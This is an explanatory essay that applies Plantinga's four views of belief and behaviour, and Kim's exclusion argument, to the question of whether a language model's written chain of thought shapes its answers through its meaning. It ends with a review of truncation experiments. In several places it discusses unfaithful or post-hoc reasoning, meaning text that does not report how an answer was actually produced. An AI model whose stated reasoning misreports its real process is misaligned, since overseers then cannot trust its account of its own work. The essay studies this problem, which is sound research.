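# Semantic epiphenomenalism and the causal role of a language model's written reasoning

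## Plantinga's distinction and how a language model writes its reasoning

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often write out a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. The passage usually reads like the steps that lead to the answer, but a model could write it and reach the answer by some other means. One may therefore ask whether the written reasoning affects the answer at all and, if so, whether it does so because of its meaning.

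Philosophers of mind have long asked whether beliefs cause behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999) defines epiphenomenalism as the view that physical events in the brain cause mental events, but mental events have no physical effects. Thomas Henry Huxley, who held this view in 1874, compared mental events to a locomotive's steam whistle, which contributes nothing to the engine's work. William James, who rejected it, wrote of a shadow that has no influence on the traveller's steps. According to the encyclopedia's article *Mental Causation*, C. D. Broad in 1925 counted as epiphenomenalist both the position that mental events cause nothing and the weaker position that they do cause things, but only because of their physiological characteristics.

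### One belief, two kinds of property

In *Evolution versus Naturalism*, the philosopher Alvin Plantinga develops a version of the weaker form for beliefs. He starts from materialism about human beings, the view that a person has no immaterial part such as a soul. On that view, a belief has to be something physical and lasting in the brain, such as a set of neurons connected in a particular pattern.

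Such a structure has what Plantinga calls neurophysiological properties. These include the number of neurons in it, how they connect with one another and with muscles and sense organs, and the rate and intensity at which they fire. If the structure is a belief, it also has a content, which is what is believed. In Plantinga's example, the content is that naturalism is all the rage these days. Having that content is a semantic property of the belief, and so is being true or false, since whether a belief is true depends on its content.

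A belief's neurophysiological properties could affect behaviour through electrical impulses that leave the neural structure, travel along the usual channels and make muscles contract. It is much harder to see how the belief's content could affect behaviour. When a soprano sings a word on a high note and shatters a glass, the pitch breaks the glass and the word's meaning plays no part. Plantinga asks whether a belief's content likewise plays no part in causing behaviour.

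To keep human pride out of the matter, Plantinga asks about an imaginary population of creatures much like humans, on a planet much like Earth, who evolved by unguided natural selection. He finds four ways their beliefs might relate to their behaviour, exactly one of which must hold. (Plantinga (2000), in *An Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, counted five; this section uses the later list.) A creature that believes a tiger is near and runs away can serve as an example for all four.

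1. **Plain epiphenomenalism.** Beliefs do not cause behaviour. Something else, perhaps neural impulses that form no part of the belief, makes the creature run, and the belief has no place in the causal chain. Plantinga borrows the name from Huxley but applies it to any view on which belief stays out of the chain, whether or not the view also treats mind and matter as separate things.
2. **Semantic epiphenomenalism.** Beliefs do cause behaviour, but not by virtue of their content. The neural structure that is the tiger belief sends impulses to the legs because of how it is wired and how it fires. That it is a belief about a tiger makes no difference. Plantinga notes that the philosopher Robert Cummins went so far as to call this the "received view" of how belief and behaviour are related.
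3. **Causation by content, maladaptive.** Beliefs cause behaviour by virtue of their content as well as their neurophysiological properties, but the creatures would be fitter without them. The creature runs because of what it believes, and running, let us suppose, is what provokes tigers.
4. **Causation by content, adaptive.** Beliefs cause behaviour partly by virtue of their content, and the behaviour helps the creatures to survive and reproduce. Plantinga supposes that this is the common-sense view of the human case.

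Plantinga used the distinction to argue against accepting both naturalism, which he defines as the belief that there is no God or anything like God, and the theory that human beings evolved. Natural selection acts on behaviour, so if the content of beliefs has no effect on behaviour, selection cannot favour true beliefs over false ones. He argues that a person who accepts both views therefore has a reason to distrust every belief they hold, including those two. The distinction does not depend on whether this argument succeeds.

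### How a language model writes

Plantinga wrote about evolved creatures, not software. Applying his four possibilities to a language model's written reasoning is therefore an analogy, and whether it holds depends partly on how the model produces that reasoning.

A language model works with tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the model's whole job is to take a sequence of tokens and produce one more. Software around the model adds the new token to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence, and this goes on until the answer is complete. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the cycle as a formula:

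$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

Here $S_0$ is the user's question, $S_k$ is the sequence after $k$ cycles, $M$ is the model, and $\oplus$ means adding the new token to the end. (Strictly, the model gives a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, often with some randomness.) The model produces the chain of thought and the answer by this same process, and the chain of thought comes first.

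Suppose a user asks a model to multiply 17 by 24. The model may write that 17 times 20 is 340, then that 17 times 4 is 68, and then that the answer is 408. When it produces the token "408", its input contains the question and both partial products.

In each cycle, the model turns every token in the sequence into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and transforms these vectors through a series of layers, of which a small model may have about thirty. At each layer, the model computes a token's new vector using only the previous layer's vectors for that token and the tokens before it. These vectors are the model's hidden states, also called activations. The model computes its probabilities for the next token from the last layer's vector at the last position. So each new token depends on hidden states that the model has computed from the question and all the text written since.

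Levy and colleagues stress that the hidden states carry nothing from one cycle to the next that the tokens do not already determine. Given the same sequence, the model would compute the same hidden states again. In practice, systems store some of them to save work, but storing them adds no information. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person who is solving a problem on a whiteboard and whose memory goes blank every ten seconds. In each interval the person can read the board, think, and add one word. Writing down intermediate results would help, but the board need not show every calculation, since the person may do several in their head before adding a word. The person might also use abbreviations or apparent gibberish that an onlooker would misread.

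The analogy shows why the text could matter a great deal, but not that the model always uses it. Although each written token is available to every later cycle, *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that later computation may not use it.

### Reasoning models

Chains of thought first attracted attention in 2022 as a way to prompt models. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that users got better answers to simple logic and arithmetic problems when they gave a model examples of written-out reasoning, or just asked it to think step by step. Developers then began to train models to reason this way. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning model as one that its developers have explicitly trained to reason at length in a chain of thought before it acts or gives its final output.

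The training method is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem and the training adjusts it towards the kinds of attempt that score well. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the first of these models to reach the public, and credited reinforcement learning with teaching it to think productively in its chain of thought. According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, all major general-purpose models now go through reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. The question about written reasoning therefore applies to the ordinary output of current systems, which may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they begin the answer.

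### Two routes from question to answer

When the model in the example produces "408", its input includes the partial products 340 and 68, and it may add them. In that case the answer comes through the written text. But the input also still includes the question, which the model processes again in every cycle. It may therefore compute 408 directly from "17 times 24" in its hidden states, and would then have reached the same answer whatever the lines in between contained. This second path is called a latent route. The design of a language model doesn't force it to use only one route, and an answer may depend partly on both.

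Several researchers have drawn these options as causal diagrams. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) uses three variables: the instruction to the model, the chain of thought and the answer. In a "causal chain", the instruction shapes the chain of thought, which alone shapes the answer. In a "common cause" diagram, the instruction shapes both, but the chain of thought doesn't affect the answer. In a "full connection", the instruction shapes both and the chain of thought also shapes the answer. In "isolation", neither the instruction nor the chain of thought affects the answer, which comes straight from the question or from chance. A language model generally has the full connection, because each token can draw on everything before it, but according to the paper it can behave like any of the other three. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) applies the same diagrams to reasoning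 models and says that under a common cause the chain of thought is more like an explanation of a hidden belief than like reasoning.

The two routes can also both contribute to an answer, in proportions that can be measured. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) adds a hint to a question and divides the resulting change in the answer into a direct effect, which remains when the chain of thought is held fixed, and an indirect effect, which passes through the chain of thought.

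There is direct evidence that a latent route is sometimes available. *MicroLens* (2026) describes a viewer that translates hidden states into their highest-ranked words. In one case, the answer to a question was Canberra, and that word ranked first in the hidden states at the question mark from layer 25 of the model's 34, long before the model wrote "Australia" in its reasoning. Hidden states at the question mark cannot depend on later tokens, so the reasoning did not put the word there. This establishes that the model had the answer early, but not whether it used that early result when it wrote the answer.

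A model also cannot do every calculation latently, within its hidden states. Korbak and colleagues trace this limit to the transformer, the network design that nearly all frontier models share. Information in a transformer travels only from lower layers to higher ones, so a path that stays inside the hidden states can have no more steps than the model has layers, however many tokens the model writes. Writing a token allows further steps because it feeds a result from the top layer back in at the bottom. Multiplying 17 by 24 may well fit within thirty-odd layers, but a calculation of several hundred steps, each of which needs the result of the last, has to pass through the text at some point.

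For long problems of that kind, then, the text must affect a correct answer unless the model guesses or remembers the answer. But the argument does not show that the text works through its meaning. Korbak and colleagues concede that a model could in principle use tokens to mean something quite different from what a reader would take them to mean. They think current models do not, because training on human writing has given them a strong tendency to use language roughly as people do. That is an empirical claim, separate from the point about layers.

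### The four possibilities applied to text

In the analogy, the written reasoning corresponds to the belief and the answer to the behaviour. Like the neural structure, the text has two kinds of property. Its form is which tokens it contains, how many, and in what positions. Its content is what it says when read as ordinary language, and so what makes it true or false. Levy and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between "reasoning tokens" and "reasoning text", which is those tokens as a reader of English interprets them.

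| Plantinga's possibility | Beliefs and behaviour | Written reasoning and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain epiphenomenalism | Beliefs do not cause behaviour | The reasoning has no effect on the answer |
| Semantic epiphenomenalism | Beliefs cause behaviour, but not by virtue of their content | The reasoning affects the answer only through its form |
| Causation by content, maladaptive | Content helps to cause behaviour, and the creatures would be fitter without it | What the reasoning says affects the answer, and answers would be better without it |
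| Causation by content, adaptive | Content helps to cause behaviour that aids survival | What the reasoning says affects the answer, and answers are better for it |

The match is closest in the first two rows. "Adaptive" in Plantinga's sense means good for survival and reproduction, and the quality of answers is only a rough measure of that. Plantinga's four possibilities also exclude one another because each describes the beliefs of a whole population, whereas a single chain of thought can contain some sentences that determine the answer and others that have no effect on it.

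Reasoning that merely accompanies an answer belongs in the first row. Like Huxley's whistle, it has no effect on the result. The model writes out the partial products but gets 408 through internal computation that doesn't use them, and it would have given 408 without writing them. Semantic epiphenomenalism is the subtler claim that the text affects the answer but its meaning does not, so removing the text could well spoil the answer. Quanta Magazine compares this to a pinball machine, which runs on coins regardless of the motto stamped on them.

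Text can help a model through its length alone, even if its meaning contributes nothing. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of work on how models reason in several steps, describes two benefits of writing tokens. They serve as an external memory for intermediate results, and they give the model extra computation, since each new token brings another pass through all the layers, whatever the token means. A model that gained only the second benefit would need its chain of thought but would do as well with a different text of the same length. The very long calculations cannot work this way, because a row of identical dots gives the model more room to compute but does not carry any intermediate result back to the first layer.

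Levy and colleagues describe another way, with an example from arithmetic. The Catalan numbers are a sequence in which each number can be calculated from those before it. A program might write 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and then the sixth number, 42. Another might add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 from every number it reads. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, subtract 10 from the last, and report 42. Neither program could work without the numbers it writes. The second program's numbers are false if read in the ordinary way, and their ordinary meaning plays no part. Still, the case doesn't quite fit semantic epiphenomenalism, because the numbers do stand for the right intermediate results in the program's own code. Someone who counts a private code as a kind of content will want to place the case further down the table.

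The first program's list has a different shortcoming, which is that it shows results without the calculations that produced them. It is therefore at best a partial account of the process. Researchers call written reasoning faithful to the extent that it accurately reports what produced the answer. Levy and colleagues are right to distinguish faithfulness from causal effect, because a text can help produce an answer and still report poorly how the answer was produced.

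Researchers disagree about where in the table current models belong. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) separates three views: that the visible text is the reasoning process itself, that the benefit comes from the added computation, and that the reasoning happens in the hidden states, with the text as a partial interface to it. The paper favours the third as a default for research, but notes that many experiments change the visible text and the amount of computation together, which makes it hard to tell the views apart. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Quanta Magazine that chains of thought resemble the mumbling people do to jog their memories, in which the words barely matter. That is close to semantic epiphenomenalism, though Kambhampati does not use the term. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), which he co-wrote with Valmeekam,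 Stechly and others, examines whether the meaning of the intermediate tokens explains their usefulness.

The word "epiphenomenal" is still uncommon in machine learning, and researchers who use it usually mean it in the sense given in the first row. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) applies it to steps that a model writes after it has settled on an answer and that don't change the probability of that answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues use "decorative" in much the same way, for steps with minimal causal impact. *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* (Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore, 2026) reports that answers are often causally independent of the *content* of the chain of thought. Taken literally, this could mean either that the text had no effect or that the model needed some text but could have used one that said something else.

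## What it takes for reasoning to work through its meaning

A cause has many properties, and usually only some of them matter to a given effect. *Mental Causation* uses the example of a square paperweight dropped into soft clay. The paperweight's shape accounts for the shape of the dent and its mass for the depth, while its colour and price make no difference. In a 1989 example from the philosopher Fred Dretske, a soprano's note shatters a glass because of its pitch, not its meaning.

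Which properties of a cause matter depends on the effect. If a soprano sings "the theatre is on fire" and a glass breaks, it breaks because of the pitch, but the audience heads for the doors because of what the words mean. Similarly, the length of a chain of thought affects how much electricity the model uses, regardless of what the text means. The open question is whether the meaning affects the answer that follows.

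### Plantinga's test

Plantinga gives what he calls a rough and ready test in *Against “Sensible” Naturalism* (2007), his reply to the philosopher Paul Draper on the website Internet Infidels. One event causes another by virtue of a property P if and only if the first would not have caused the second without P. The test gives the right result for the soprano. The glass would still have broken if she had sung nonsense syllables at the same pitch and loudness, but not if she had hummed the phrase softly two octaves lower. So the glass broke because of the pitch and loudness of her singing, not its meaning.

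A belief can pass the test even if it is false. Plantinga imagines a creature that shares a bathtub with an alligator, has some false belief about its situation, and leaps out. If a belief with different content would not have made the creature leap, the false belief caused the leap by virtue of its content. Likewise, written reasoning that leads the model to a wrong answer because it contains a wrong total works through its meaning as much as correct reasoning does.

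The phrase "without P" is vague when the test is applied to a chain of thought. Consider the model that writes the partial products 340 and 68 and then answers 408. Whether it would have given that answer if the text had not stated them depends on what the text would have contained instead. The text might have been empty, contained other numbers, or given the same products in a form that no longer counts as stating them. Each replacement can lead to a different answer. The test can also fail when a second cause would have produced the same effect, as a latent route may.

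Ernest LePore and Barry Loewer proposed a more careful version in 1987, which *Mental Causation* sets out. On their account, one event's being F brings about another event's being G when four conditions hold:

1. The first event causes the second.
2. The first event is F and the second is G.
3. If the first event had not been F, the second would not have been G.
4. Being F and being G are logically and metaphysically independent of each other.

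The third condition is Plantinga's test. The fourth rules out trivial cases, such as explaining a decision's effect by the decision's property of having had that effect. In the encyclopedia's example, Gus decides to turn on the light, and the decision makes his finger flip the switch. If the event in his brain had not been a decision to turn on the light, the movement would not have been a flipping of the switch, so the decision passes.

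Critics reply that the third condition is too easy to meet. If every heavy paperweight in a shop is red and every light one is blue, replacing a red paperweight with a blue one makes the dent shallower, although colour has nothing to do with it. A stricter test would remove the property in question and keep every other property that might explain the effect, for example by painting the heavy paperweight blue. Mental properties seem to fail this test. If the event in Gus's brain kept all its physical properties but was no longer a decision to turn on the light, his finger would presumably still move. Philosophers say that the physical properties *screen off* the mental one.

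LePore and Loewer concede this, but point out that the stricter test can also be run in reverse. If the event had still been a decision to turn on the light but had different physical properties, Gus would normally still have flipped the switch. By that standard the physical properties would be irrelevant too, which hardly anyone believes. Louise Antony objected in 1991 that the two directions are not equivalent. LePore and Loewer were defending Donald Davidson's theory that no strict laws govern the mental. On such a theory, Antony argued, nobody can say what a decision with different physical properties would have caused.

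Both directions of the stricter test are thought experiments for brains, but one of them can be carried out on text. A researcher can reword a passage without changing its meaning and see whether the answer stays the same.

### Changing content alone

Plantinga relies on the other direction, in which the content changes and everything physical stays the same, when he argues that semantic epiphenomenalism is likely if materialism is true. He suggests that a neural structure would have made the same contribution to behaviour if its content had been different. Boudry and Vlerick (2014), in *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth*, discuss his comparison of a belief to a ball that shatters a window. The ball may be a birthday present, but that is not why it breaks the window.

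They object that the comparison fails because a ball can stop being a birthday present without any change in its weight or speed, but a belief's content can't vary independently of the physical facts. Materialists generally hold that content *supervenes* on the physical, meaning that content can't differ without some physical difference, which may lie partly in the creature's surroundings. If so, a belief with the same physical properties and a different content is impossible, and it makes little sense to ask what it would have caused.

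Boudry and Vlerick reject a view they call "arbitrary content labelling", which they illustrate with a calculator. A key represents 3 because of how it connects to the circuit, not because of its label. Someone who swaps the labels on the 3 and 4 keys and finds that each key still works as before would therefore be wrong to conclude that the keys' meaning makes no difference to the result. Anyone who used the calculator would soon notice that the key marked "3" was not the 3 key. Boudry and Vlerick think belief works similarly. A state that never disposed its owner to avoid snakes, given a wish not to get bitten and suitable other beliefs, would not be the belief that snakes are dangerous.

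One of Plantinga's two replies is that people can reason sensibly about impossible suppositions, such as what would follow if 2 were greater than 3. This conflicts with the standard theory of such conditionals, on which "if A had been the case, B would have been" is true whenever A is impossible, whatever B is. On that theory, Plantinga's conditional is true, but so is the opposite conditional, that the belief would have caused quite different behaviour. He may be right that the standard theory is too crude, but he did not work out a replacement, and no one could check the result of a test that depends on impossible cases.

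Plantinga's other reply, in *Evolution versus Naturalism*, grants the objection for the sake of argument. On reductive materialism, having a certain content is the same as having a certain combination of neurophysiological properties, so content is part of the causal chain because those properties are. He argues that they would have the same effects whether the content was true or false, so natural selection would still not favour true beliefs. He reaches the same conclusion for non-reductive materialism, on which content is a further property that appears when a neural structure becomes complex enough. Even if this reply defends his argument about evolution, it gives up the thought experiment as support for semantic epiphenomenalism, because the dispute is now about whether the truth of a belief makes a causal difference, rather than whether its content does.

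The supposedly impossible case is possible with sentences, because a sentence's meaning depends on convention. In older British usage "billion" meant a million million, and now it usually means a thousand million, so the same string of tokens can mean different things to different communities of readers. But this is no use as a test, because a language model that receives the same tokens will compute the same probabilities whichever convention its readers follow. The result is certain in advance, and as with the relabelled calculator, we learn nothing from it about how the machine works.

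### The exclusion argument

The exclusion argument, which the philosopher Jaegwon Kim refined over several decades, gives a more general reason to doubt that content can cause anything, and it does not depend on impossible suppositions. Kim directed it at non-reductive materialism. Many philosophers accept that view because creatures with very different bodies seem able to share a mental state. A person, a dog and an octopus can all be in pain, so pain can hardly be identical with any one kind of neural activity. Each case of pain must instead have its own physical *realiser*, the state that plays the role of pain in that creature.

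In the outline of the argument below, M is a mental property, P is the physical property that realises it, and B is a piece of behaviour.

1. M is not identical with P.
2. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. B is a physical effect, and P is sufficient for it.
3. Behaviour does not systematically have two separate sufficient causes.
4. So M has no causal work left to do.

Step 2 rests on a principle philosophers call the completeness of the physical. According to *Mental Causation*, one common defence is that physicists have not yet had to appeal to anything mental to explain a physical event. Step 3 rules out overdetermination, where an event has two independent causes and each is sufficient, as when two assassins shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him. It would be an odd coincidence if every human action were caused this way.

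The argument needs few assumptions. *Kim on Causal Exclusion* (Beakley, 2002) quotes a passage in which Kim says that the problem arises "from the very notion of causal explanation" and an ordinary understanding of cause. The argument also explains why passing a counterfactual test may not satisfy a critic, since behaviour may depend on M only because M depends on P, and P causes the behaviour. The encyclopedia calls a property in M's position a freeloader.

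The exclusion argument applies almost unchanged to written reasoning. The arithmetic that turns a sequence of tokens into probabilities for the next one is sufficient for the result, and it includes no term for what the tokens mean. If the argument is sound, the meaning of a chain of thought never affects what the model writes next.

But if the exclusion argument rules out content as a cause, it rules out form too. Which tokens a text contains, and how many, are not basic physical properties. The same token can be stored as charges in a memory chip or as magnetised spots on a disk, and in each case the physical state is sufficient for whatever the machine does next. By steps 1 to 4, then, neither the length of a text nor its wording would have any causal effect. Semantic epiphenomenalism holds that form has causal effects and content does not, and the exclusion argument cannot support that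 contrast.

Causes can be rivals in two ways. A latent route and the written text are like the two assassins, in that each could produce the answer without the other. A researcher can in principle block one and see what happens. The meaning of a text and the tokens that carry it are not independent, because nobody can remove the tokens and leave the meaning in place. Experiments can settle the first kind of rivalry, but the exclusion argument is about the second.

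### Proportionality and intervention

Two well-known responses to Kim start from the idea that a more detailed cause is not always a better one. Stephen Yablo argued in 1992 that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, meaning that it should include what made the difference and leave out what did not. In his example, a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things sees a scarlet triangle and pecks at it. The triangle's being scarlet was sufficient for the peck, but the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson triangle. Redness is therefore the better candidate for the cause, even though the triangle was red only by being scarlet.

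Yablo thought that mental properties relate to their physical realisers roughly as red relates to scarlet. If Gus's neurons had fired in a slightly different pattern that still amounted to a decision to turn on the light, he would still have flipped the switch. The exact pattern is therefore too specific to be the proportional cause, while the decision has about the right level of specificity.

Proportionality turns the metaphysical question of whether a chain of thought works through its meaning into a series of comparisons. Suppose a model's answer depends on a text that states there are 408 bottles. If the model gives the same answer when the text has "four hundred and eight" or "thirty-four dozen", but a different answer when the text states a different number, the proportional cause is the text's meaning. If the model gives that answer only when the text has the numeral "408", the cause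 is the wording. If it gives the same answer with any text of the same length, the cause is the length. The result could differ between models and between problems.

In James Woodward's interventionist account of causation (2003), X causes Y, roughly, if some intervention on X would change Y. The intervention must set X from outside and affect Y only through X. Barometer readings correlate with storms, for example, but moving the needle by hand does not cause a storm. Good reasoning and good answers could similarly be correlated only because both depend on the question. When a researcher replaces the written reasoning with text of their own choosing, that text no longer depends on the question, so any difference in the answer must come from the text.

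Philosophers dispute whether interventionism rescues mental causation. Michael Baumgartner argues that it does not, because an intervention on a mental property would have to leave its physical realiser unchanged, which is impossible. Woodward replies that one should hold fixed only those factors that can vary independently of the one under study. For example, an experimenter changing a gas's temperature would not try to hold the motion of every molecule constant. Woodward's view seems to better describe how scientists work. Vaassen (2023), in *Mental Causation for Standard Dualists*, goes further and argues that on current theories of causation, mental phenomena stand a good chance of being causes even if they are not physical.

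A defender of Kim can accept all these comparisons and still insist that dependence is not causation. This is a real disagreement, but further experiments would not reduce it.

### A strong thesis and a weak one

The claim that the meaning of written reasoning does nothing can be read as either of two theses. The strong thesis is that content never has any causal effect beyond that of its physical basis. The weak thesis is that the answer does not depend on what the text says, in the sense that it does not change with the meaning, or changes when only the wording does. The opposite of the weak thesis is easier to state, and an experiment can support it.

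Let $q$ be the question, $r$ the reasoning text and $a$ a possible answer. $P(a \mid q, r)$ is the probability that the model answers $a$ when its input is $q$ followed by $r$. If the answer is several tokens long, this is the product of each token's probability given everything before it. Researchers can calculate it from the model's output probabilities, or estimate it by running the model many times and counting how often it answers $a$.

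Now let $F$ be the complete form of the text, every token in its place, and let $C$ be its content. For any language model,

$$P(a \mid q, F, C) = P(a \mid q, F)$$

Once the tokens are given, adding a description of what they mean does not change the model's output probabilities. This is the screening-off result again, and it is what the strong thesis amounts to when applied to text. It holds by construction, because the model's only input is tokens. It therefore holds both for a model that uses every step of its reasoning as a careful mathematician would and for one that ignores the text altogether. Similarly, if materialism is correct, the marks on a page and the state of a reader's brain determine what the reader does next, and adding a description of the meaning does not change that.

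No edit to a text could confirm or refute the strong thesis. As long as the language's conventions stay fixed, any edit that changes the meaning also changes the tokens, so a defender of the thesis can always attribute the effect to the tokens. Two researchers who disagreed about the thesis would predict the same result for every experiment. If it is true, it is true of calculators, language models and people, so it cannot explain why one model's reasoning matters and another's does not.

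Semantic epiphenomenalism about text is the view that a model's written reasoning affects its answer only through the text's form. If "form" covered every difference in tokens, this would be true of every model whose reasoning had any effect. For the term to pick out some models and not others, it has to mean that the text affects the answer only through features that can vary independently of what it says, such as its length or style.

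The opposite of the weak thesis has two parts. Let $r'$ be a text that differs from $r$ in what it says, so that together with the question it implies the answer $a'$ instead of $a$. Let $r''$ be a text that says the same as $r$ in other words. The reasoning works through its meaning, in the testable sense, to the extent that

$$P(a' \mid q, r') \gg P(a' \mid q, r) \quad \text{and} \quad P(\cdot \mid q, r'') \approx P(\cdot \mid q, r)$$

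The left-hand condition is that when the meaning of the reasoning changes, the answer changes accordingly. The right-hand condition is that the whole distribution of answers stays about the same when only the wording changes. Plantinga notes in *Against Materialism* that an English speaker and a German speaker can believe the same proposition and express it in entirely different sentences, so even a translation counts as a rewording, as long as the model can read the language.

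The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they assign to each answer. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. It is a good measure of whether an answer stays the same when the reasoning is reworded. It is not enough for the left-hand condition, because it measures how far the distribution moves but not toward which answer. A garbled text that made a model guess at random could move the distribution as far as a clear text that led it to $a'$.

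### An invented example

In an invented example, a shop receives 17 crates of 24 bottles each. Nine of the bottles are broken, and a model is asked how many are whole. It writes: "Seventeen crates of 24 bottles make 408 bottles. Nine are broken, so I need to take 9 from the total." It then answers 399. The text ends before the subtraction, so the model cannot copy the answer from it.

A researcher puts four other texts in place of this one and has the model produce only the answer.

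- **No reasoning.** The model has to answer straight after the question.
- **A changed number.** The text has 418 where it had 408, and is otherwise the same. It now implies 409.
- **A rewording.** "The delivery comes to thirty-four dozen. Nine got smashed, and those have to come off." Thirty-four dozen is 408, so this still implies 399. The researcher adjusts the rewording until it has as many tokens as the original.
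- **Dots.** A row of dots replaces the text, again with the same number of tokens.

Semantic epiphenomenalism makes no prediction until we specify which feature of the text's form matters, so the table gives it two columns. One assumes that length helps the model, because more tokens allow more computation. The other assumes that familiar phrasing helps, because text that looks like a worked solution prompts the model to recall the right kind of answer. The remaining columns assume a model that does not use its reasoning and a model that relies on the reasoning's meaning.

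| Text before the answer | Plain epiphenomenalism | Semantic epiphenomenalism: length | Semantic epiphenomenalism: familiar phrasing | Causation by content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with 408 | 399: 0.95 | 399: 0.95 | 399: 0.95 | 399: 0.95 |
| No reasoning | 399: 0.95 | 399: 0.40 | 399: 0.40 | 399: 0.40 |
| 418 instead of 408 | 399: 0.95 | 399: 0.95 | 399: 0.95 | 409: 0.93; 399: 0.02 |
| Reworded | 399: 0.95 | 399: 0.95 | 399: 0.40 | 399: 0.95 |
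| Dots | 399: 0.95 | 399: 0.95 | 399: 0.40 | 399: 0.40 |

All four models behave alike with the original text, so a reader can't tell them apart from the reasoning and answer alone. Removing the text distinguishes the model that ignores it from the other three, but doesn't distinguish those three from one another. Replacing the text with dots identifies the model that needs only length, but doesn't separate the model that needs familiar phrasing from the one that needs the content, since dots supply neither. Only changing the number leads the content-driven model to a different answer from all the others. The total variation distance between its first and third rows is 0.93, and nearly all the probability that 399 loses goes to 409.

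If changing 408 to 418 changes the answer to match, that alone does not show that the model uses the meaning of the text, because the edit also changes its form. The model might subtract 9 from whatever number comes before the word "bottles", ignoring the rest of the sentence. The researcher can test for this by changing the meaning and the wording together. Replacing the number with "thirty-five dozen" makes the implied answer 411 and leaves no numeral for the total. The researcher can also include a number without asserting it: "It would be a mistake to count 418 bottles, since there are only 408." A model that follows the meaning answers 399, while one that uses the first number answers 409. No finite set of such edits rules out every shallow rule, but each new kind of edit that the answer follows makes the remaining rules more contrived. A rule that gave the right result for all of them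 would be hard to distinguish from understanding the sentence.

Content can also matter when the answer stays at 399. The question contains everything needed to work out the total, so a model that reads "418" may detect the error and correct it. In that case, the content affected the model's computation but not its answer. Plantinga's test correctly implies that the claim that there are 418 bottles did not cause the answer by virtue of its content, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model ignored the text. Researchers can avoid this problem by making an edit that the model cannot check against the question.

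Real models need not fit any single column. Consider one that can do the whole sum in its hidden states, but takes the total from the text in 60 per cent of runs when there is one. Leaving slips aside, the changed number would give

$$P(409 \mid q, r') = 0.6 \quad \text{and} \quad P(399 \mid q, r') = 0.4$$

Without any reasoning, the same model would answer 399 every time, as it does with the original text. The reasoning would therefore seem to have no effect if we tested it only by removing it, even though its content determines the answer in most runs.

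## Removing reasoning or cutting it short

The most direct way to test whether a chain of thought affects the answer is to remove part of it. Researchers either cut the text off partway through or delete a single sentence.

To cut the text short, a researcher first lets the model finish its reasoning and answer, then splits the reasoning into sentences. The researcher presents the question again with no reasoning, then with the first sentence, then with the first two, and so on until all of it is included. Each time, the researcher adds a closing phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is" to make the model answer at once. The researcher uses these forced answers and their probabilities to find the earliest point at which the model would have given its original answer.

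Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced this test, which they called early answering, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They were looking for post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes to fit an answer it has already reached. They tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and its chains of thought averaged only four sentences.

The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60 per cent of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions. The model hardly needed reasoning for the easiest science set, where it scored 96 per cent either way. On AQuA, reasoning raised its score from 28 to 43 per cent.

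Reasoning can also change answers without improving them. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service examination, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet cutting it short changed more answers than on any other set except AQuA. On HellaSwag, where the model chooses how a passage continues, reasoning lowered accuracy by almost five points. If the content of the reasoning caused this drop, HellaSwag is an example of maladaptive causation by content, but truncation can't show whether it did.

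### The commitment boundary

Scalena and colleagues applied the test to newer models, which write much longer chains of thought. They used three open-weight models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. The problems came from MATH-500 and AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science).

Let $X_i$ be the question, the first $i$ of the $n$ sentences of reasoning, and the phrase that forces an answer. The *step confidence* $p_i$ is the probability of the most likely first token of the answer at that point:

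$$p_i = \max_t P(t \mid X_i)$$

So $p_0$ is the model's confidence without reasoning and $p_n$ its confidence after all of it. The *commitment boundary* $i^*$ is the sentence that raises confidence the most:

$$i^* = \arg\max_{1 \le i \le n} \, (p_i - p_{i-1})$$

An appendix instead defines $p_i$ as the probability of the first token of the *eventual* answer. The two definitions agree whenever the eventual answer is already the most likely one. They can differ before then, because a confident guess at another answer raises the first measure but not the second.

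Confidence tended to rise in one large jump rather than gradually. Over 3,119 chains of thought from gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was a median of 4.6 times the second largest. The position of the jump depended mostly on the model. This boundary came after 13 to 23 per cent of the tokens for gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, depending on the problem set, and after 43 to 68 per cent for gpt-oss-20b. After the boundary, confidence stayed above the midpoint between $p_0$ and $p_n$ in every case.

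The text before the boundary seems to contribute to the final answer. In many chains of thought, the model was confident of a different answer for a while and then dropped it. On MATH-500, such chains of thought from gpt-oss-20b averaged 688 tokens, against 306 for those that went straight to the final answer. When the model attempted the same problem again, it mostly passed through the same wrong guesses. Sentences opening with words like "wait" or "but" were about as common after the boundary as before it, so the style of the text didn't indicate whether the model had settled on an answer.

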